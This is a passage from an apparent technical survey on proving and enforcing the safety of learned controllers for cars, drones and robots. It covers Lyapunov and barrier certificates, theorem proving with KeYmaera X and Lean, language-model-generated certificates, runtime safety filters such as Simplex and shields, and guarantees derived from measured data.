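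The solver works with a square matrix that has one row for each product of variables up to half the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree six needs 10 rows if it has two variables. With a drone's 12 variables, it needs 455 rows and the matrix has more than 100,000 unknown entries. Raising the degree, which may be necessary to find a certificate at all, makes the matrix much larger.

Some stable systems, including the two-variable example above, have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree that works for all states. If y starts at a large value K, x grows by a factor of e^(K−1)/K before it starts to shrink. V must be larger at the start than at that peak. But as K increases, a polynomial's value at the start grows only like a power of K, while its value at the peak grows exponentially, so the condition fails for large K.

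*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) tested the approach with SOSTOOLS, a standard toolbox, allowing five minutes per system. SOSTOOLS found an acceptable Lyapunov function for 68 of 109 systems from the control literature, and for 174 of 400 polynomial systems generated by a program. Three tools that learn certificates as neural networks succeeded on between 44 and 63 of the 109. The classical method therefore remains a good first choice for small polynomial systems, but a neural network controller is usually not a polynomial.

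### Training the controller and certificate together

Neural networks can represent functions that no polynomial matches, but training gives no guarantee that the result meets the conditions. The solution is a loop between a program that learns and a program that looks for errors. An early version comes from Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, work they first presented in 2019. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's version has these steps:

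1. Train the controller to imitate a textbook linear controller, since a random one often makes the system unstable and training then fails.
2. Train V on sampled states. The penalty at each state is max(0, V one step later − V now + a small margin). If V goes from 4.0 to 4.3 and the margin is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, but if V falls to 3.5, the penalty is zero.
3. Train both networks together, repeatedly searching for states where V rises and adding them to the training data.
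4. Give both networks to a sound verifier. If it finds a violation, add that state to the data and return to step 3.

Step 3 searches by following the slope of the penalty uphill. This is a fast form of falsification, so only step 4 gives a proof.

Yarbrough and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network is a valid Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so the verifier's task is as hard in the worst case as the network checks described earlier. Their tool, Hyperlyve, makes the task manageable by splitting the box into regions where the network is linear. Within each region, V is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The slope of V is also constant there, so checking whether V decreases only requires handling the curvature of the dynamics. In one example, a network with eight units split the box into 16 regions. Ten of them violated a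 condition, and each gave the learner a new state to train on.

Designers can also choose a form for V that automatically satisfies some of the conditions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a network G that never sends two different states to the same output, and define V as half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0). Whatever the weights are, this V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so the verifier only has to check that it decreases.

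Most of these proofs leave out a small region around the target because V and its decrease both shrink to zero there, so a slightly loose bound can't show whether V is still falling. Hyperlyve leaves out states within a millionth of the target, while two rival tools leave out those within about a ten-thousandth and a hundredth. A proof with such a gap shows that the system gets close to the target but not that it settles there, though the difference hardly matters for a car aiming at a lane centre.

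### What learned certificates cover

Training on individual states does not tighten the verifier's bounds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li et al., 2024) therefore uses certified training on boxes of states that together cover the whole operating region. After each pass, the program splits every box that still fails into two. For a drone model with six variables, training began with about 46,000 boxes and ended with 29 million, 95.6% of them already proved. The verifier α,β-CROWN then split the rest further until it had proved them all.

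The table compares the results with the best earlier certificates, which were trained on counterexamples. Each share is the certified volume divided by the volume of the box that the system was meant to operate in.

| System | Variables | Earlier: time to verify | Earlier: share of box certified | Shi and colleagues: time | Shi and colleagues: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 42% | 1.8 s | 88% |
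| Steering along a path | 2 | 39 s | 51% | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 2.2 min | 0.2% | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 h | 0.06% | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Same drone, state estimated from sensors | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.0007% | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

These times exclude training, which took Shi and colleagues 1.5 hours for the six-variable drone and 2 hours for the eight-variable one. The verifier also started with the boxes left over from training. Without them, it had not finished the eight-variable case after 12 hours.

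The improvement is large, but coverage falls quickly as variables are added, as the last column shows. Geometry explains part of the drop, since a ball that touches every side of its box fills 79% of it in two dimensions but only 8% in six and 1.6% in eight. Even so, a proof that covers 1% of the box applies only to a drone that starts fairly close to hovering. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only low-dimensional systems, none of which is a full drone model.

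Certification time depends on more than the number of variables. In Yarbrough and colleagues' tests, Hyperlyve took 77 seconds to certify a model of an epidemic in ten connected populations, which has ten variables and no controller. It took 53 minutes to certify a two-joint robot arm with only four variables. The arm's controller is a network with four layers of 64 units, and the certified box allows each joint to move just 22.5 degrees either way. Two competing tools ran out of time on the arm and a third returned an error. Hyperlyve checks already trained controllers and cannot yet design them.

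The comparison also favours Hyperlyve, because Hyperlyve proves less than two of its rivals. Those two certify a set of starting states from which the system reaches the target, while Hyperlyve only checks the conditions throughout a given box. As the two-variable example showed, a trajectory can leave a box in which every condition holds. Before relying on the result, engineers would still have to work out the smaller set of states inside the box from which the system reaches the target.

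A neural network does not always certify a larger region than a simple formula. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared five neural designs with a quadratic function on two systems with two variables each. On the pendulum, their best network certified an average area of 132, and the quadratic certified 60. They then enlarged the box in steps, without further training, until verification failed. On the path-steering task, this gave the quadratic an average area of 56 and the best network 24. Every run took minutes, so trying the quadratic first takes an engineer little time.

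Similar methods exist for systems with random disturbances, where a certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports certificates for random processes with three to five variables. An earlier method had found none for processes of that size.

### Proving theorems about motion and decisions

The certificates so far apply to one machine with fixed parameter values. An engineer may prefer a theorem about a car that switches between accelerating and braking, one that holds for every braking strength and reaction time. Such a car is a hybrid system, meaning that it mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems.

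*The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes how to model a car and its controller as a short program that repeats any number of times. In each round, the car either brakes or, if a test C holds, accelerates, and then moves according to its equations for a while. The theorem states that if the car starts in a permitted state, it is safe after every possible run of this program. Because the model does not specify how the car chooses when both options are open, the theorem applies to any controller that accelerates only when C holds, including a neural network that is not modeled in the proof.

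For the braking car, let A be its strongest acceleration and T the longest time between decisions. After accelerating for T seconds the car has travelled vT + AT²/2 and has speed v + AT, and it must still be able to stop. Working this out gives the test

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (1 + A/b)(vT + AT²/2)

At 20 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 36.0 m away. The proof is by induction, using the barrier function h. Braking keeps h constant, and accelerating when the test holds leaves h non-negative, so h is non-negative after any number of rounds. Because A, b and T are symbols, a manufacturer can substitute its own values without repeating the proof.

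Engineers can find the test for when the car may accelerate by attempting the safety proof. Platzer explains that if the model lets the car accelerate at any time, the proof cannot be completed, and the condition needed to complete it is the test. An engineer can then use a network verifier to check that a trained controller never accelerates when the test fails. Together, the proof and this check show that the car is safe on trips of any length. The vehicle can also run the test as it drives to check the controller.

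A simpler model can also make a proof feasible. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X chooses its advice from a table that divides the possible states into half a trillion regions. Platzer says a direct proof about the whole table would have been infeasible without a symbolic summary of its behaviour.

Results from KeYmaera X are highly trustworthy because a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code checks every proof, and researchers have verified the underlying logic in two other theorem provers. But the guarantee assumes that sensor errors stay within known limits, and Platzer regards justifying those limits as the real remaining challenge. The other drawback is that an expert usually has to guide the proof.

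### Certificates and proofs from language models

Finding a certificate takes insight, but checking one is comparatively mechanical. A sound checker rejects invalid certificates, so a wrong guess only wastes time. Language models are therefore well suited to proposing certificates, because they are trained on a great deal of mathematics and the checker can catch their mistakes.

Fu and colleagues' system, SLyM, uses a small language model to propose which terms V should contain, such as x² or x·eˣ, and a conventional optimiser to find the coefficients. They trained the model partly on problems made by choosing V first and then constructing a system in which V falls. SLyM found acceptable functions for 92 of the 109 published systems, compared with 68 for SOSTOOLS. It succeeded on 54% of 600 generated systems. The base model's training data may have included some of the published systems,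 although many of the functions SLyM found differ from the published ones. Fu and colleagues also accepted some candidates after numerical tests rather than a formal proof, so fewer than 92 of the functions may be formally proven.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard by counting a success only if every condition has a proof. A language model proposes a certificate and often a controller too. In one problem, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² and a formula for the controls. This h is positive at every starting point and negative throughout the disc, so the remaining condition was that h rises wherever it equals 0. Automatic solvers proved the easier conditions but timed out on this one, which contains a cosine. The language model then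 wrote a proof for Lean, a general theorem prover whose small kernel checks each step. Lean rejected two attempts and accepted the third.

The system solved 81 of 105 benchmark problems, including 66 of the 80 from the literature but only 8 of the 14 new ones with many variables. Without feedback on failed attempts, it would have solved 63. It solved 57 using automatic solvers alone, which Cao and colleagues liken to the setup of *BarrierBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark for barrier functions. The full system also solved eight of the ten problems that the *BarrierBench* method had failed to solve.

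Cao and colleagues compared LLM2Cert with five older tools on the 51 problems that at least one of those tools could handle. The older tools certified 19 by their own criteria, but only 11 of those passed when Cao and colleagues rechecked them without allowing small numerical errors or gaps around the target. Four of the eight failures came from a sum-of-squares tool. LLM2Cert certified 40 of the 51, although it missed two that older tools had solved. Most of its proofs still depend on conventional solvers, which settled 253 of the 296 conditions in the successful cases. Those solvers are much larger programs than Lean's kernel, so they are more likely to contain errors.

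Language models can also write the proofs that KeYmaera X needs. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) tests this on five difficult problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear plant. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none of them. With GPT-5, the paper's program proved all five within a limit of eight runs and $24 of model use, including one whose proof had taken a human expert three days. For this result, the model wrote a short summary after each failure and worked from that. When it worked from the full record of its failed attempts instead, it proved only two.

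In one problem, a forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers but can add animals only at unpredictable times. The proof, a 49-line script, uses a strategy of topping up both populations to the level at which births and deaths balance, so the numbers stay constant however long the department has to wait. This works if neither population starts above that level. In a separate test, the program had to find the strategy and starting conditions itself, and it succeeded on four of the five problems.

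These systems do much of the work of guessing a certificate and writing the proof. Five problems are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the systems already save experts considerable time. Engineers still have to supply the equations of motion, the limits on braking and sensor error, and the requirement itself. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025) studies whether language models can also write the formal model of a motion problem. That step is riskier to automate because Lean and KeYmaera X can reject a faulty proof, but only measurements on the real vehicle can reveal a model gap.

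## How can an unverified controller be kept safe while it runs?

Many learned controllers are too large for the proofs described so far, and some change with every software update. An engineer can leave such a controller unproven and place a safety filter between it and the machine. The filter passes on each proposed action if the machine could still avoid danger after taking it, and otherwise substitutes a safer one. Then only the filter needs a proof, and the filter may be a few lines of arithmetic even if the controller has millions of weights.

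For the braking car, those lines compute h = d − v²/(2b), the distance left in front of the car after full braking, as derived in the previous section. The car can still stop in time as long as h is not negative. Filters differ in how early they intervene and in how much engineers must know about the system to build one.

The unverified controller can also be a person. In *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026), a program translates a human's arm movements into poses for a humanoid robot. When the human rolled both fists around each other in front of the chest, the robot's body parts collided in nearly half of the poses. A filter reduced the share to about 1.3%. With the filter, the robot copied the movement slightly less accurately, and each computation took 4.0 ms instead of 0.8 ms.

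### Switching to a simple backup

The Simplex architecture, which dates back to the 1990s, pairs the unverified controller with a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe. A decision module chooses which one controls the system. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the backup keeps the system within its limits forever. The decision module has to switch to the backup before the system leaves these states. A common method is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the system can move in one time step, and to switch as soon as the state is outside the smaller set.

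For the car, the backup is full braking and the recoverable states are those with h ≥ 0. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s, h falls by 2.7 m in the 0.1 s between checks. The decision module therefore brakes fully at the first check where h is below 2.7 m, which at this speed means the obstacle is less than 36.0 m away. The KeYmaera X theorem gave the same threshold for when the car may accelerate.

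*S3A* (2012) reports that engineers had used Simplex on remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. The backup controller in Simplex has to work differently from the main one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that running several copies of a learned component gives little protection, because the copies tend to share the same faults.

The backup needs a proof of its own, which rules out many good controllers. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks at run time. The general idea, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), is to compute where the backup would take the system and always keep the latest safe trajectory in reserve. For example, before a car accelerates for 0.1 s, a program predicts the path the car would take if it then followed the backup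 until it stopped. If that path is free of collisions, the car accelerates and the program stores the backup's commands. If not, the car carries out the commands stored one step earlier. As long as the prediction model is right, a bad backup can make the car needlessly cautious but cannot make it crash. Mehmood and colleagues applied this to groups of F-16 aircraft with neural network controllers, and proved that the aircraft would not collide even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

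### Shields computed from a formula

A shield is a filter on a controller's actions, computed automatically from a temporal logic formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses much the same game as the corridor robot's synthesis tool. That tool picks one winning action for each situation, while the shield lets the unverified controller choose any action that is certain to keep the system in the winning set, here the states from which the controller can always prevent a violation.

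One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. It also refills a nearly empty tank to at least 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres during the three seconds that a closed valve must stay closed. The game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

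The engineer needs only the formula and an abstraction of whatever affects safety. In the example, the heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, which a learning algorithm can work out while the shield protects the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some course of events allowed by the abstraction could then lead to a violation that no later action could prevent. The shield therefore interferes as little as possible for that abstraction, but a coarse abstraction makes it block more. The guarantee no longer holds if the real system does something the abstraction rules out, for example if a pipe delivers 3 litres a second.

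### The smallest change that keeps the condition

With Simplex, the car drives freely until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can, while a barrier-function filter intervenes gradually. The filter lets h fall no faster than α × h per second, where α is a positive number the engineer chooses. It picks the action closest to the controller's proposal that keeps within this limit.

Suppose the car is 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and α = 1. Then h = 40 − 33.33 = 6.67 m. Since h falls at the rate v(1 + a/b), the condition is

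20 × (1 + a/6) ≤ 6.67, which gives a ≤ −4.0 m/s²

If the controller proposes to coast, the filter brakes at 4.0 m/s² instead, but it leaves a proposal to brake at 5 m/s² unchanged. At h = 0 the condition becomes a ≤ −6, which is full braking.

The table shows the highest acceleration that each design permits at 20 m/s, for a car that can accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

| Distance to obstacle | h | Barrier filter, α = 1 | Barrier filter, α = 3 | Simplex |
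|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 35 m | 1.7 m | −5.5 | −4.5 | −6.0 |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

With α = 1, the filter begins to restrict the car at 60 m, almost twice its stopping distance. People often complain that filters are too cautious in this way. A larger α delays the intervention, but if the car decides every 0.1 s, an α above about 10 could let it use up the whole margin between two decisions.

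Excessive caution can also be dangerous. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle with a safety system that slowed it sharply whenever it strayed from its path near an obstacle. A separate component limited how fast the vehicle could steer at low speed, to protect the steering system. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the vehicle could not steer fast enough and drifted off its path, so the safety system slowed it down, which limited its steering even further. The vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection, although each component did what its designers intended.

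For a machine with many joints, the filter finds the closest permitted action by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. This is fast enough for real robots, taking well under 1 ms in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026).

### When no permitted action is left

A barrier filter works only if the machine can always take some action that meets the filter's condition. With the correct b, full braking always meets it. Suppose the designer assumed b = 8 m/s² but the brakes can manage only 6 m/s². At 20 m/s and 26 m from the obstacle, the filter computes h = 26 − 25 = 1 m and, with α = 1, requires braking at 7.6 m/s². The brakes cannot achieve this, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

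This happens in practice because engineers often cannot find a barrier function that fully accounts for a complicated machine's limits. Backup barrier functions avoid the problem by computing a suitable set of states while the machine runs. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) explains the method. The engineer supplies a small set of states that are clearly safe and a backup controller that can hold the system there within its actuator limits. At each step, a program simulates the backup controller from the current state. The filter allows only actions after which the backup could still reach the small set without breaking a limit. For the car, the small set could be "stopped in front of the obstacle" and the backup could be full braking. The simulation would then reproduce h. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) develops the method for vehicles with limited braking.

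In a simulation in *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an ordinary barrier filter had no permitted actions left, and the system exceeded its input and power limits. The version with a backup met all the constraints because it looked ahead and intervened earlier. If the filter's optimisation still has no solution, *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) recommends switching to the backup.

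Sometimes no action is safe, as for the car that is 20 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. Full braking still reduces the impact speed to about 13 m/s. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter that handles such cases by moving towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. The system ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, which regained its balance after a light push without touching the boxes around it. These trials were demonstrations only, with no count of failures, and the filter has no formal guarantee because of errors in learning.

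### Looking ahead

The last kind of filter uses reachability analysis, so the engineer doesn't have to supply a barrier function. The analysis computes, usually on a grid, the largest set of states from which the machine can stay safe. The filter leaves the controller alone until the state reaches the edge of that set. No correct filter can be less restrictive, but *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that the computation scales poorly with the number of state variables. Barrier functions need less computation but may cover a smaller set.

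Predictive filters avoid computing the safe set by searching at each step for a short plan that starts with an action close to the proposed one, keeps the machine safe, and ends in a state from which it can stay safe. Without this last requirement, a filter that looked two seconds ahead could accept a plan for a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, because full braking covers only 28 m in that time. The car would still hit the obstacle, since it needs 33.3 m to stop.

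In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) compared a predictive filter, a fast barrier filter, and a combination in which the barrier filter corrects the predictive filter's output. They rolled balls at a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot and a G1 humanoid. The table shows how often the robots avoided the balls.

| Test | Predictive | Barrier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball at 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
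| One ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Two balls at 1.0 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Humanoid, yoga ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The barrier filter considers only the present moment, so the robot tended to back away from a ball instead of stepping aside. The filter also ignored how fast the robot can move, and faster balls caught up with the robot. The predictive filter planned better but updated its commands too slowly. An ordinary planner that only had to keep its path free of obstacles failed all ten runs with a single slow ball. The percentages appear to rest on about ten runs each, so the difference between 90% and 100% means little, but the two filters together did at least as well as either alone in every test.

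The proof behind the combined filter assumes the robot instantly reaches any commanded velocity. Yamaguchi and colleagues show that the real robot is also safe if its leg controller shrinks velocity errors faster, by some margin, than the filter lets h fall. Often nobody knows how fast the errors shrink, because the leg controller is itself learned or supplied as a closed product. In that case, they suggest starting with very cautious settings and relaxing them until the robot performs well enough. This is sensible, but it is tuning by trial and error, so the theorem no longer guarantees safety.

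*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested filters trained entirely on synthetic warehouse data on a wheeled delivery robot. With either of two such filters correcting a simple planner, the robot completed all ten randomly arranged obstacle courses. That planner alone completed at most four, and the best planner without a filter completed seven. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, by the formula used earlier for road tests. The barrier value dropped slightly below zero at times, which the proof does not allow. The robot still avoided collisions because its designers had enlarged the obstacles in its map.

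Filters also reduce collisions for robots that follow language instructions or see only through cameras. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), the share of episodes with a collision fell from 66% to 27% while task success barely changed. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) reports fewer collisions but occasionally more timeouts.

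### Errors in what the filter measures

All these filters need an accurate estimate of the state. A 10% overestimate of distance made the car with the 36 m rule crash, and the same error would cause a crash with the Simplex design, which switches to full braking at about the same distance.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that turning laser-scanner readings into a map of obstacles was a major difficulty. When a ball rolled through the scene, a map made directly from the readings marked only 11% of the occupied cells, and a standard method that builds up confidence over time marked 25%. Their own method, which also spreads each detection to neighbouring cells and keeps a cell marked until the evidence against it is strong, marked 98%. A filter that used either of the other maps would have treated most of the ball as empty space.

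*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) reports that, in simulation, such errors made a safety filter both less safe and more obstructive. A robot carried objects near the two terminals of a battery. With exact measurements, the filter cut the rate of hazardous episodes from 18–30%, depending on the object, to 0.5% or less. In another test, the measured clearances were wrong by twice the filter's 10 mm safety margin. The filter still reduced hazards from 26.9% to 9.4%, but the robot completed its task in only 37.5% of episodes, compared with 45.5% without a filter.

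An error in the filter's model can also stop a robot from doing its task. In simulations of the electrical-switching humanoid, turning the equipment by 5° without updating the filter's model kept the robot from pressing the switch. In tests on the real robot, the filter intervened more than three times as often when the robot stood in a different place. The robot made no unintended contact when the filter's model of the equipment matched the scene.

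### Checking the model while the machine runs

A filter's proof also depends on the dynamics, such as the value of b. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a method for checking them during operation. It uses a safety proof in KeYmaera X to generate small programs called monitors, each proved correct. A controller monitor checks whether the verified model allows a proposed action. A model monitor checks whether the model's physics can explain the change between successive measurements. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² for 0.1 s, its speed should fall by 0.4 m/s. If it falls by only 0.3 m/s, the proof no longer applies, and the system switches to a fallback action. Simplex monitors usually check only whether the control is safe, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, while ModelPlex monitors check the whole model.

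A monitor may detect a wrong model too late to keep the machine safe. Suppose the car is 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the barrier filter with α = 1 is in control, but the road is wet and the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². The filter first commands braking at 4.0 m/s², which the wet road allows, so the monitor finds nothing wrong. The command passes 5 m/s² about 0.9 s later, when the car is travelling at 15.7 m/s with 23.2 m left. The car now needs 24.7 m to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer note more generally that the fallback is provably safe only if engineers know a limit on how far reality can differ from the model and leave enough margin for it. For the car, this means computing h with the weakest braking it might have. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the monitors to systems whose true state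 is not known exactly.

Engineers can apply the same idea to other parts of a robot's software. *Programming Safe Robotics Systems*, by Desai, Qadeer and Seshia, presents Drona, a programming framework, and demonstrates it on a patrol drone. The drone's route planner may come from an outside library that nobody can fully check. Engineers therefore test the rest of the software on the assumption that the planner behaves in a certain way, and wrap the planner in a module that checks this assumption in flight and starts a recovery procedure if the planner is about to violate it. The monitors must also be free of programming errors. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes how to carry a KeYmaera X proof through to the program that the machine executes, including its arithmetic.

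### Learning behind a filter

A filter lets a reinforcement learner explore on a real machine without risking errors that would do too much damage. Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish two ways to connect such a filter, which they call a shield. In preemptive shielding, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, the learner chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe choice. Post-posed shielding also works with a finished policy that nobody can retrain.

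When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer can give the learner either a penalty for proposing it or the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, the learner has no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions. Even with a penalty, the final policy may still propose some, so the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The only information the shield needed was which side of the car was less than 60 pixels from a wall, and computing the shield took two seconds. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in every test, including small grid worlds, a water tank and an Atari game, but all the tests were simulations with simple safety rules.

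Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used a KeYmaera X proof as the filter. Their learner controlled a car following another and could choose only actions that the proof allowed. After 100,000 training steps, the policy never crashed in tests from 12,848 starting states, while a policy trained without the proof crashed from 10,492 of them. But the safe policy was not a useful cruise control, because it followed the other car properly from only 473 starting states and fell too far behind from the rest. The policy trained without the proof followed properly from just 72, which shows that the learning algorithm itself was weak.

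Fulton and Platzer also tested what happens when the model is wrong, by sometimes moving the cars two units closer together. Whenever the model monitor detected a mismatch, the learner could try any action, because the proof no longer showed which ones were safe. When the cars were moved in 5% of steps, the policy crashed from between three and seven starting states. In a further test, they rewarded the learner for returning to situations that the model describes. At the highest disturbance setting, 50%, this reduced the crashes from 41 to 34.

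*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a safety filter need not limit how good a policy can become. If the filter prevents every violation and blocks only what it must to do so, standard learning algorithms that converge without a filter converge to the best safe policy with it. The barrier filter with α = 1 blocks more than it must, because it forbids coasting at 40 m, which is still safe. A learner behind that filter can do no better than the best policy the filter permits.

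The learner may also come to depend on the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent trained with a filter may perform badly without it, although this does no harm if the filter is always present. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes advantage of this dependence by using the same filter in training and in operation, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid needless corrections. The policy is then suited to that filter. If engineers change the filter, for example by raising α so that the car brakes later, they should test the policy again and may have to retrain it.

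## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics are learned from data?

The barrier filter's proof in the previous section was correct, but the car still hit the obstacle on the wet road because the filter assumed braking of 6 m/s² and the brakes could deliver only 5 m/s². If the filter had assumed 5 m/s², it would have begun to slow the car 60 m from the obstacle instead of 53 m, and the car would have stopped in time.

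Engineers have to get such a number from measurements, and no set of measurements covers every road. Some fit a model to the measurements and analyse it, while others derive a controller or a certificate directly from the measurements. Either way, they need an assumption that lets them draw conclusions about situations they did not measure, and Samari and colleagues sort the available guarantees by that assumption. Engineers may assume that their measurements are a random sample of the conditions of use, that the dynamics cannot change faster than some known rate, or that the equations have a known form.

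### Random samples

Suppose engineers record 688 stops, picked at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, and use the weakest braking they saw. By the same calculation as for road tests, they can be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of future stops will have weaker braking, because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just below 0.1%.

This is the simplest case of the scenario approach. Researchers call such results "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to the 99.9% confidence and "approximately" to the 1% of exceptions. Cutting the chance of being misled from one in a thousand to one in ten billion raises the number of stops only from 688 to 2,292. Cutting the share of exceptions from 1% to 0.1% at 99.9% confidence takes 6,905 stops, and no finite number of stops brings it to zero.

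The approach can also produce a whole barrier function. Engineers record single steps of the system, and a solver searches for coefficients that meet the barrier conditions at every recorded step. A function with more coefficients can more easily fit the data by chance, so it needs more recorded steps. Samari and colleagues give a sufficient number, (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + m), where ε is the share of steps allowed to violate the conditions, β is the accepted chance that the true share exceeds ε, and m is the number of quantities the solver chooses. For ε = 1%, β = 0.1% and m = 21, that is 5,582 steps.

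Allowing exceptions to the barrier condition weakens the guarantee, because the safety argument needs the condition to hold at every state the system visits. If it fails on 1% of states, the car may drive into one of them. Each recorded step should also start from a new random state. Restarting a real car 5,582 times is impractical, so Samari and colleagues consider the approach mainly suitable for simulators, which reintroduces the gap between the model and the real car.

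### Limits on the rate of change

A Lipschitz constant limits how much an output can change per unit change in the input. Suppose engineers know that braking strength changes by at most 0.05 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. They measure it at 1, 3, 5 m/s and so on, so every speed in the range is within 1 m/s of a measured one. If the weakest measurement is 5.3 m/s², the brakes deliver at least 5.25 m/s² at every speed in the range. If the measurements are exact, this guarantee involves no probability.

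A certificate's condition must hold at each sampled state with a margin of at least the Lipschitz constant times the largest distance from any state to its nearest sample. Engineers can check the margin only after the solver has finished, and if it is too small, they need a finer grid.

Like the cells in controller synthesis, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. At twenty points per variable, a drone with twelve variables needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ measurements. Engineers also have to know the constant. They can calculate it if they know the dynamics, but otherwise they have to estimate it from data, which requires further assumptions about smoothness. Abrupt changes, such as a road turning to ice within a metre, violate any moderate constant.

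### Known structure

Knowing the form of the equations can reduce the data to a single short run. Suppose a cart obeys

next speed = A × speed + B × command

but nobody knows A or B. In the recording, the cart coasts from 10 m/s to 9.8 m/s, and then a command of 1 takes it to 10.104 m/s. Engineers want to know what the rule "command = −0.5 × speed" would do. They look for two weights that combine the recorded speeds, 10 and 9.8, into 1, and the recorded commands, 0 and 1, into −0.5. These are 0.59 and −0.5. The same weights applied to the speeds one step later give 0.59 × 9.8 − 0.5 × 10.104 = 0.73. Under this rule, each step therefore multiplies the speed by 0.73, and the cart slows towards rest from any speed.

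The result is exact even though the engineers never calculated A or B, but the recording must be rich enough. If the cart had coasted in both steps, both commands would have been 0, and no weights could combine them into −0.5. Samari and colleagues describe extensions to equations with squares and higher powers, for which engineers list the terms that might occur, and to noisy recordings, for which they usually need a bound on the noise. The guarantee depends on the assumed form of the equations. If air drag grows with the square of the speed and the engineers left that term out, the guarantee has no basis.

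Guarantees can also rely on monotonicity, which means that the dynamics preserve an ordering of states. For example, if two cars brake equally hard, the one that starts farther from an obstacle and slower always stays farther away. A single recorded stop that ends 3 m short of the obstacle therefore shows, without a Lipschitz constant, that the car also stops safely from every start that is both farther away and slower. Samari and colleagues report that methods using monotonicity need far less data than those using Lipschitz constants.

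| What engineers assume | Data they need | What they can conclude for a system without random disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| The samples are independent and match the conditions of use | Many separate runs | The result holds except in a small share of cases, with a chosen confidence |
| The dynamics change no faster than a known rate | A grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables | The result holds everywhere on the grid's range |
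| The equations have a known form | Often one run | The result holds wherever that form is right |

### Gaussian processes

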